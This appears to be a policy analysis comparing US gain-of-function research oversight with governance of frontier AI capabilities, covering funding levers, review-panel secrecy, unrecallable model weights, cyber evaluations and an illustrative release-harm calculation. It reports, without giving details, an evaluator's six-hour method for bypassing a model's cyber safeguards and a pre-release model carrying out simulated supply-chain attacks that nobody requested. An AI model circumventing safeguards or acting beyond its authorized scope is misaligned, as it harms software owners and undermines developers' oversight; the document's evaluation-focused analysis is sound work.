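According to the law firm Butler Snow's summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, the 2026 policy requires universities to monitor privately funded projects. This duty extends federal leverage somewhat, but it is still much weaker than a ban, as the table shows.

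| Who pays for the experiment | What the 2026 policy requires | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency | No DGOF research; independent review of potential DGOF research | Refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the money |
| A foundation or company, at a university with federal life sciences money | The university checks the project and reports it once a year if it is risky | Penalize the university for failing to report |
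| A company with no federal money | Nothing, though the policy encourages equivalent oversight | Count a lack of oversight against it if it later seeks federal funding or contracts |

A foundation could therefore pay for DGOF research at an American university, and the university would comply with the policy by reporting it. The policy strongly encourages universities to make plans to stop such work but doesn't order them to. If the experiment involved a select agent, the separate regulations would still apply.

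The U.S. government concedes in the policy's first footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop DGOF research by all American organizations, and leaves an interagency working group to explore the options. Bills introduced in Congress in early 2025 would also have worked through grants. According to GAO, one would bar federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function research, and two others would create an independent board to approve federal funding. The first bill could stop a university from accepting a foundation's money for such research, because the university would risk its federal grants. As GAO describes them, none of the bills would apply to a company that doesn't want federal money.

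A complete ban would need a law that applies to the experiment itself and a clearer definition than the 2026 policy has. An agency can decide case by case what to fund, but people who face prosecution or fines are entitled to know in advance what is illegal, and "substantial risk" is too vague for that.

### The 2026 penalties

An institution or researcher that breaks the policy may lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The penalties cover deliberately false attestations and failures to recognize and report DGOF research that nobody had anticipated. A researcher's violation may also count as her university's, which gives the university a strong reason to check her work.

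Five years without life sciences funding would devastate a medical school, and officials might hesitate to do that over one laboratory's mistake. The policy sets only a maximum, so they can impose a lighter penalty, which will probably deter people better if officials are more willing to use it. The penalty for failing to recognize a problem is harder to defend. It encourages scientists to look carefully, but a scientist who notices a dangerous result six months late can't report it without admitting the delay. Agencies could reduce this problem by promising in their guidance to be lenient with anyone who reports a mistake promptly after discovering it.

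The policy also provides a basis for lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If a court treated the whole of a $2 million grant as the loss, that person would owe $6 million plus the penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest mistakes.

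A false statement counts under the Act only if it is *material*, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. New awards must therefore include the recipient's confirmation that compliance with the policy is material. This helps the government but doesn't guarantee that it would win, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that making a requirement a condition of payment doesn't by itself make it material. A university could still argue, for example, that its violation wasn't material because NIH had kept paying other grant holders after learning of similar ones.

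The Act may do more to uncover violations than to punish them. It lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. A laboratory technician who knows that a "no" attestation was false would have a financial reason to report it, and would know far more about the work than an auditor reading the application.

### What the public could see of the P3CO panel

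HHS kept the names of the P3CO panel's members secret. In two briefings in the summer of 2021, the panel's chair, Chris Hassell, indicated to congressional staff which agencies or departments were involved but wouldn't name the members, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Want Answers on Secretive Nature of HHS Research’s Review Process*. U.S. Right to Know reports that HHS didn't give the names to GAO either. GAO concluded in 2023 that it couldn't assess whether the panel had the expertise for its job. Hassell assured GAO that the members were qualified HHS officials, and CDC confirmed that the Select Agent Program was represented on the panel.

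HHS published the eight criteria but not how the panel applied them. It also described a proposal publicly only after the agency had decided to fund it. Outsiders therefore know least about the project that NIH refused outright in 2024, although its details would have best shown what the panel considered unacceptable.

In a 2026 report, GAO found that risk review procedures across HHS were generally consistent with federal biosafety guidance, but it criticized how little the public could learn about the results. In December 2024, HHS agencies reported to the White House on the risks they found in DURC projects and the measures they took, but they had not published this information. Food and Drug Administration officials said they don't publish such information because nobody requires them to. NIH officials told GAO that their agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year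 involving the agents covered by the DURC policies.

Staff at CDC and at the HHS office that coordinated the P3CO reviews supported releasing general information, such as how many projects an agency had rejected because of risk. GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and said it would ensure transparency once the new policy was ready. By December 2025, HHS still hadn't carried out GAO's 2023 recommendation on the panel's membership and criteria.

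### The case for secrecy

HHS officials told GAO that agency staff had received threats because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. Named reviewers could be threatened too, and some of the best candidates might refuse to serve. Making proposals public could also let rivals copy unpublished ideas. NIH says confidentiality lets reviewers criticize a proposal frankly.

A published verdict can also be an information hazard. If the panel explained in detail why it had refused an experiment, it would tell a hostile reader which experiment experts believed would work, so HHS has a good reason to keep those details secret.

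These arguments don't justify withholding information that wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen, such as the number of refusals or the specialties on the panel. The Federal Select Agent Program already publishes how many restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied each year. Since June 2025, NIH has required universities to post the minutes of their biosafety committees, and it posts the committees' membership lists itself.

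Secrecy prevents anyone outside from checking whether the panel treats similar projects alike. The experts who assessed the iGEM projects disagreed widely about the same summaries, so there is no reason to assume a panel would be consistent. Secrecy also hides good work: if the P3CO panel had found a way to make the bird flu experiments safer, other laboratories could have used it if the panel had made it public.

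Under the 2026 policy, the new panel must "provide the names" of its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a report on its recommendations every year. The policy doesn't specify whether the names go to the public or only to other officials. The annual report may leave out sensitive information about individuals and anything that might compromise security. Universities' reports on privately funded work go to their funding agencies and then to the White House, and the policy doesn't require anyone to publish even the totals. The public may therefore learn how often the panel approves federal projects but not how much risky research takes place outside its authority.

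The panel could publish its full membership but not who reviewed which project, which would give reviewers some protection against harassment. Auditors with security clearance could read complete files, including refusals, and report whether similar cases got similar verdicts. Published criteria, such as those RAND has proposed, would help the auditors and let outsiders judge the panel's reasoning without seeing the experiments.

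### Levers over AI developers

The leading AI companies get their money mainly from investors and customers, so a threat to withhold research grants would hardly affect them. The government buys AI services and could attach conditions to its contracts, but a company that disliked them could turn down the contract, much as a private laboratory can forgo a grant.

Much of the oversight in the United States depends on companies' own promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's capability thresholds, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate until Version 3.0 dropped it on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

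A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful developer may produce the dangerous capability anyway. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic could also make the change on its own authority, whereas a virologist can't rewrite the terms of her grant. Such promises can still influence companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 without an order from a regulator.

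California's 2025 law gives these promises some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. The state could therefore penalize a company for ignoring a published commitment to pause, but not for openly removing one.

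The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it. An auditor could still find problems and embarrass a company into fixing them, if the company gives the auditor enough access and lets it publish the findings.

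Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028 and, unlike the accord, doesn't depend on a company's willingness to take part. The earliest those audits could start is January 2028, 15 months after the accord. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, that length will grow about 13-fold in those 15 months.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. These powers apply to American companies that offer their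 models in Europe, but they are less suited to models that a company uses only internally.

| Lever | Does it legally bind a developer that takes no public money? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on grants or contracts | No | The developer can decline the money |
| A company's own framework | Not by itself; California can enforce what a large developer publishes | The company can rewrite it |
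| White House accord | No | Nobody can enforce it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if the law covers the developer | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it offers a model in Europe | Weaker hold on models used only internally |

American biology policy has mostly relied on the kind of lever in the first row. The select agent rules are closer to the European law because they apply regardless of funding, and they are the better precedent for regulating a private AI company.

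### Why nobody can recall a published model

Even the power to withdraw a product has limits once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's involvement, share copies, and retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer can take down the original download and forbid further use in its license, but it can't delete the copies, and people who mean harm will ignore the license.

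Published research methods have the same problem. Officials can order a laboratory to destroy a dangerous virus and check that it did, but they can't make readers forget how the researchers produced it. A journal can retract a paper, but copies stay on thousands of computers, and the retraction may draw attention to them. The federal biosecurity board debated the bird flu papers before the journals published them, because a recommendation to leave out the details would have been useless a month after publication.

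Weights are easier to use than a paper in one respect, because a model can explain the steps and answer questions, while a paper's reader must already have the skill it assumes. But the largest models need expensive hardware, which at first keeps many people from running them. That protection weakens as computers get cheaper and programmers find ways to run the same model on less powerful machines.

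If the European Commission ordered the withdrawal of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer could cut off European customers that day. If the weights had already been published, the same order would stop their official distribution, but every existing copy would still work. Regulators who want to prevent harm from those copies have to act before the developer publishes the weights. The developer also has to protect the weights from theft, because a stolen copy is just as hard to recall.

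## Carrying the review over to an AI capability

Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, so reviewers have to judge a dangerous AI capability before the developer publishes the weights. Since 2023 several groups of researchers have suggested modeling this review on the biology rules. They have borrowed different parts of the rules, and most have left out the weighing of risks against benefits.

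### Seven effects rewritten for language models

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) took the seven effects that the federal biosecurity board listed in 2007 and rewrote each one for language models.

| Effect in biology | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| More harmful consequences | Persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
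| Disrupted immunity | Output that moderators and fact-checking tools can't reliably catch |
| Resistance to treatment, or evading detection | Behavior that developers can't predict, detect or control |
| Greater stability or spread | Disguised malicious code, and harmful text produced faster than people can check it |
| Wider host range | Lower costs, so that more people can misuse a model |
| More susceptible population | Growing dependence on AI and less trust in information |
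| New or revived agent | New kinds of harm, and automated versions of known attacks |

The comparison is inexact in places. The closest equivalent of host range would be the range of people or computers a model could harm, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis apply the term to the range of people who could afford to do the harm.

A bigger difficulty is that almost any capable language model fits the list of effects. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this and conclude that research on language models and generative AI can count as DURC. In biology, the list was only one of three tests a project had to meet. On its own, it doesn't help a reviewer decide which models to examine first.

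They don't want to prohibit the research, and they think the label would have political value as a sign that governments take the technology seriously. They recommend using standard tests for deliberate abuse, having independent testers try to provoke harmful behavior, and publishing the results alongside the model. They would also divide responsibility among developers, the companies that build on their models, and users.

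Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that the review doesn't transfer fully to AI, because generative models have no single purpose, which makes their benefits hard to assess, and most developers don't need government grants. But their proposal leaves open who would weigh a model's harms against its benefits, and what that person could order.

### Tests, warnings and data

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) applied the seven effects more narrowly, concentrating on AI models that could help cause a pandemic or comparable harm to animals, plants or the environment. For each effect, they described abilities that testers should look for, such as helping to make an animal disease infectious to people. They preferred this to testing what a model knows about particular pathogens, for much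 the same reason that the 2026 biology policy has no list of agents.

They also wanted developers to decide in advance which test results would require which safeguards. When they checked the public documents of 12 developers in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such thresholds. They expected AI to do biology a great deal of good and treated this as a reason to keep the tests narrow, but the tests they proposed measured only danger.

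A 2024 scheme for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities covers what happens after someone finds a dangerous capability. It copies how security researchers privately report software flaws so that the maker can fix them before they become public. A developer or outside researcher would report the capability to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass serious reports to the agencies best placed to prepare a defense. In one hypothetical case, testers discover before release that a model is good at attacking computers, and the government works with the developer to use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

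Like the biology rules, the scheme requires or encourages people to report what they find, but it has no equivalent of the federal panel's verdict. The coordinator could give defenders more time to prepare, but somebody else would have to decide whether the developer should release the model.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening earlier, at the data used to train biological AI models. It sorts new pathogen data into five levels. The lowest contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. At the top two levels, approved researchers would analyze the data inside a secure computer system and take out only results that someone had checked.

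The proposal for a Pathogen Data Board draws on what went wrong with the biology rules. It calls for objective definitions, because phrases like "reasonably anticipated" left too much to scientists' judgment, and for a neutral body to enforce the rules, because NIH funds much of the research it oversees. Researchers would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, which NIH's committees on access to genetic data have not offered. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists. Congress would create the board as an independent body to write the rules.

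This is the most thorough attempt to learn from the biology record, but it covers only newly created data. It also assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain a particular ability. Bloomfield and colleagues say this assumption needs more testing, and they would have to redraw the levels if models can work out how a virus behaves from its genetic sequence alone.

Other proposals spread the responsibility more widely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) assigns tasks to eight kinds of organization, including AI developers, DNA companies, laboratories and research funders. In an October 2026 podcast, Steph Guerra of RAND described a strategy with nine layers of protection, designed for disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. She argued for many layers because an attacker might get around any one of them.

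*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) includes institutional dual-use review and access tied to verified users and purposes among its safeguards for AI systems that do research. It also warns that human review may become perfunctory, which fits the anecdotal reports of university committees that approve nearly everything. Extra safeguards help when one review fails, but someone still has to decide whether a particular release does more harm than good.

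### How a model differs from an experiment

A grant proposal describes a few experiments and their purpose, but the developer of a language model can't list every use in advance. The same model may summarize contracts, tutor students and look for flaws in software. If reviewers judged the whole model at once, the value of the tutoring could outweigh the harm from cyberattacks, even though the developer could offer the tutoring without helping attackers. It is better to review one capability at a time and count only the benefits that depend on it. Removing a capability from a model is harder than dropping an experiment from a grant, because a model's skill at finding flaws comes partly from its general skill at programming. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but the underlying ability usually remains.

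Reviewing AI is easier in another respect, because reviewers can measure what a finished model does instead of forecasting it. But a biology committee can refuse an experiment before the dangerous virus exists, while AI testers need a version of the model to examine. By then someone could steal the model, or it could do harm during the tests, as in the Hugging Face attack.

Tests of AI are also easy to repeat. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) ran eight AI models ten times on each of three biology tasks and recruited experienced biologists for comparison. The biologists needed 175 hours for far fewer attempts, and the models generally outscored the median biologist. One model's instructions to a robot worked in all three trials in a real laboratory, a better record than in the simulated version of the task.

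Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Three of the models refused every attempt at the most sensitive task, which is a good sign for their safeguards but told Liu and colleagues little about whether those models could do it. Scores also depend on the choice of problems. The Italian website noze reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the benchmark was rebuilt without historical flaws, which a model might have seen in training.

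Developers can also limit access by user, which officials couldn't find a workable way to do for the details of the bird flu experiments. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can let a hospital's security team use a capability, refuse it to everyone else, and monitor how the team uses it. Reviewers therefore have more choices than releasing a capability to everyone or to no one.

Those limits depend on the safeguards that enforce them. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its researchers found a method that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the method took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

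A verdict on a model can also go out of date when someone gives the model new tools or trains it further. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genetic sequences, left out data on viruses that infect people. Chan and colleagues recount that other researchers later trained it on such data and recovered a modest ability to predict which coronavirus variants escape immunity. A biology project can change too, but a university can inspect its laboratory every year, while nobody can inspect every copy of a downloadable model. Reviewers should therefore record which version they tested and with which tools. If the weights will be public, they should also test what a determined user could add.

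### Software flaws and the cyber range

Finding software flaws is a useful test case because it is the first step for both attackers and defenders. A virologist's list of changes that would make a virus more dangerous is also useful to both sides, but making the virus takes a laboratory. Someone who knows of a software flaw needs only a computer and access to the target to exploit it.

OpenAI's framework requires its strictest safeguards when a model reaches the Critical threshold. The company's staff use tests and expert judgment to decide whether a model has reached it, and outside testers provide some further evidence. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on a set of expert-level security tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

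Separate tasks don't show whether a model can carry out an entire attack, so AISI also built a *cyber range*, a simulated company network for testing attacks. To complete it, a model must get through 32 steps without human help. Mythos Preview was the first to succeed, and GPT-5.5 was the second, completing the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model had yet completed another range, which simulates an industrial control system.

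Two successes in ten attempts show that the model can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to between 13% and 29%. AISI could run those extra attempts far more easily than a biologist could repeat a ferret experiment a hundred times.

AISI points out that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive software, and that a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. Running more attempts wouldn't fix these gaps. The results are therefore good evidence about attacks on poorly defended networks but weaker evidence about attacks on a bank with a security team on duty. They also measure only the model's usefulness for attack, not for defense. AISI could test both by giving one copy of a model to the attackers and another to the defenders, then recording how often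 the attack still succeeded.

Even a realistic test doesn't show how much difference the model makes to a particular attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an attacker's route to harm as a ladder with some rungs already in place. An intelligence agency already has most of the rungs, while a lone amateur may have very few. A model that supplies the same rungs to both may make little difference to the agency and still leave the amateur short of the top. To estimate added harm, reviewers have to consider how many attackers would reach the top because of the model.

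### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On the evening of August 6, 2026, OpenAI staff concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

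OpenAI acted before it was sure, pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and saying it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its security measures included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. "Cannot rule out" is a more cautious standard than the "non-trivial likelihood" in the biology policies, because it applies whenever testing is inconclusive. It worked here partly because OpenAI could keep testing while the precautions were in place, whereas a virologist whose project is on hold can't run the experiment to find out how dangerous it is.

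On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. The classification took 25 days from the first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra but restrict its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. The rollout began on September 3. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

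In the old P3CO panel's terms, this was approval with extra safeguards, although OpenAI itself gave the approval. The restrictions placed some burden on the company. OpenAI says securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it is describing its own sacrifice and gives no figure there.

The outside evidence supports the claim that Astra was a large advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

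OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "well-protected systems", so whether Irregular's results fit the classification depends on how well protected a system has to be to count. OpenAI also had evidence from its own assessment of an operating system, in which Astra found several unknown flaws and produced a working attack on a hardened part of the system within 12 hours.

The same assessment produced the clearest evidence of a benefit. According to Socket, OpenAI had Astra prepare reports and repairs for the flaws, and disclosed them. It is keeping the product names secret while some systems may still be vulnerable. This benefit is more concrete than most that biology committees have had to consider, because someone can count the repairs. But the count doesn't show how many attacks the repairs will prevent, because an attacker might never have found those flaws.

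Limits on users can't solve a problem that appeared in a later result, where a model carried out simulated attacks that nobody had requested. Late in September, AISI reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model completed an attack on other people's software projects in 29.2% of runs. The figure for Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

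In its technical report on Astra, OpenAI says the model stays within its authorized scope better than Sol does. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's finding. AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete a larger share of the attacks it starts, so it can complete more overall even if it starts fewer. The tasks and safeguards also differed. Approving only trustworthy users wouldn't prevent harm from a model acting outside its authorized scope, so a review also has to cover how the developer contains and monitors the model.

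### Three ways to release the same model

Reviewers can put both uses of the capability into one calculation:

Net change in expected harm = harm added by attackers − harm averted by defenders

The result is positive if a decision raises expected harm and negative if it lowers it. **All the numbers in the following example are invented.** A developer has a model that finds serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and each successful attack does $1 million of damage. Each decision covers one year, which is compared with the same year in a world where nobody has such a model.

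- With *open release*, the developer publishes the weights. Attackers carry out 300 extra successful attacks. Defenders also use the model and prevent 200 attacks, but many software owners install repairs too slowly.
- With *defenders-first release*, the developer gives the capability to selected software makers and security teams. People who get past the safeguards carry out 20 extra attacks. A rival publishes a similar model late in the year, which leads to 60 more. The selected defenders have a head start and prevent 160 attacks.
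- With *no release*, the rival's model still leads to 60 extra attacks. Defenders get it at the same time as attackers and prevent only 20.

| Decision (invented numbers) | Harm added by attackers | Harm averted by defenders | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | $300 million | $200 million | +$100 million |
| Defenders-first release | $80 million | $160 million | −$80 million |
| No release | $60 million | $20 million | +$40 million |

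In this example, keeping the model private raises harm because a rival catches up within a year. If none did, keeping it private would leave harm unchanged. The assumption that one will catch up is reasonable. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and the gap was smaller in its later results. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

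### When the sign flips

Reviewers would disagree about all of these numbers. In the iGEM study, experts' estimates of how much of synthetic biology could be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%, with an average a little under half. If the average was 45%, the lowest estimate was about one-fifteenth of it and the highest about 2.2 times as large. The next table applies that spread to the harm added by attackers and leaves the defenders' figures unchanged. The experts were answering a different question, so this is only a rough guide to how far apart cyber reviewers might be.

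| Decision (invented numbers) | Lowest estimate of added harm | Original estimate | Highest estimate of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | −$180 million | +$100 million | +$460 million |
| Defenders-first release | −$155 million | −$80 million | +$16 million |
| No release | −$16 million | +$40 million | +$112 million |

A reviewer with the lowest estimate would conclude that all three options lower harm and that open release is best, while one with the highest estimate would conclude that all three raise harm. Each option becomes harmful on balance when the harm it adds exceeds the harm it averts. Open release reaches that point once attackers add more than $200 million of damage, and defenders-first release once they add more than $160 million.

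People who disagree about whether a capability does more harm than good may still agree on who should get it first, because the ranking of the three release options is more stable than the sign of their net benefit. Defenders-first release remains the best option as long as the added harm is between about 18% and seven times the original estimate. The reviewer with the highest estimate would therefore still choose it as the least harmful option, while the one with the lowest estimate would prefer open release.

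This stability depends on a reviewer misjudging attackers by the same proportion in all three cases. A weak safeguard would break that pattern by adding harm mainly to defenders-first release. In the extreme case, thieves publish the weights at the start of the year, with the same result as open release. If the chance of this is *p*, the net change from defenders-first release is −80 + 180*p*, in millions of dollars, so the benefit disappears when *p* reaches 44%. Reviewers who think theft is that likely should demand better security first.

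Defenders' behavior can also determine whether release does more good than harm. If software owners are so slow to install repairs that the head start prevents 80 attacks instead of 160, defenders-first release does no net good. A repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, which leaves unrepaired computers in more danger than before. Developers could replace some of these guesses with measurements if they recorded how many flaws their model found, how quickly owners repaired them, and how many of them attackers exploited before they were repaired.

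A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears the harm. If a developer chooses large banks and software companies as the first to use the capability for defense, small hospitals may see more attacks even while the total falls. Reviewers should consider who bears the harm, as biology committees had to, when they choose the first users.

### What a verdict classifies

The capability is the same in every row of the calculation, and only the terms of access differ. A reviewer therefore can't say that the capability alone raises or lowers risk. The reviewer has to judge it for a particular version of the model, set of tools and safeguards, and group of users.

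Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. (AISI's 73% figure for Mythos Preview comes from a separate report.) Despite these similar scores, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group. Which company made the better decision depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how much good Anthropic's selected users did, and the scores measure neither.

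Chan and colleagues reach a similar view of AI in biology. They rate the risk of designing proteins as moderate on its own, but higher when the user can also order DNA or let the system run experiments by itself. They also cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools that found no correlation between how useful a tool could be for misuse and how easily people could get it. Of the tools classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open.

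A capability threshold is still useful as a trigger. When OpenAI labeled Astra Critical, it established that the model needed stronger safeguards, and then had to decide separately what its own staff, selected testers and the public could do with it. Each group's access needs its own decision, and a new one when the terms change. If OpenAI opened the restricted features to every paying customer, the September decision would no longer apply, even if the model hadn't changed.

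Published weights are the exception, because the developer can no longer set terms for their use. The reviewer has to judge everything anyone could do with the model. A virus that spreads between people is similar, because it doesn't stay with the scientists NIH approved. The 2026 biology policy bans funding for the most dangerous experiments no matter who does them. That approach suits releasing a very capable model's weights better than it suits a model the developer can still switch off.
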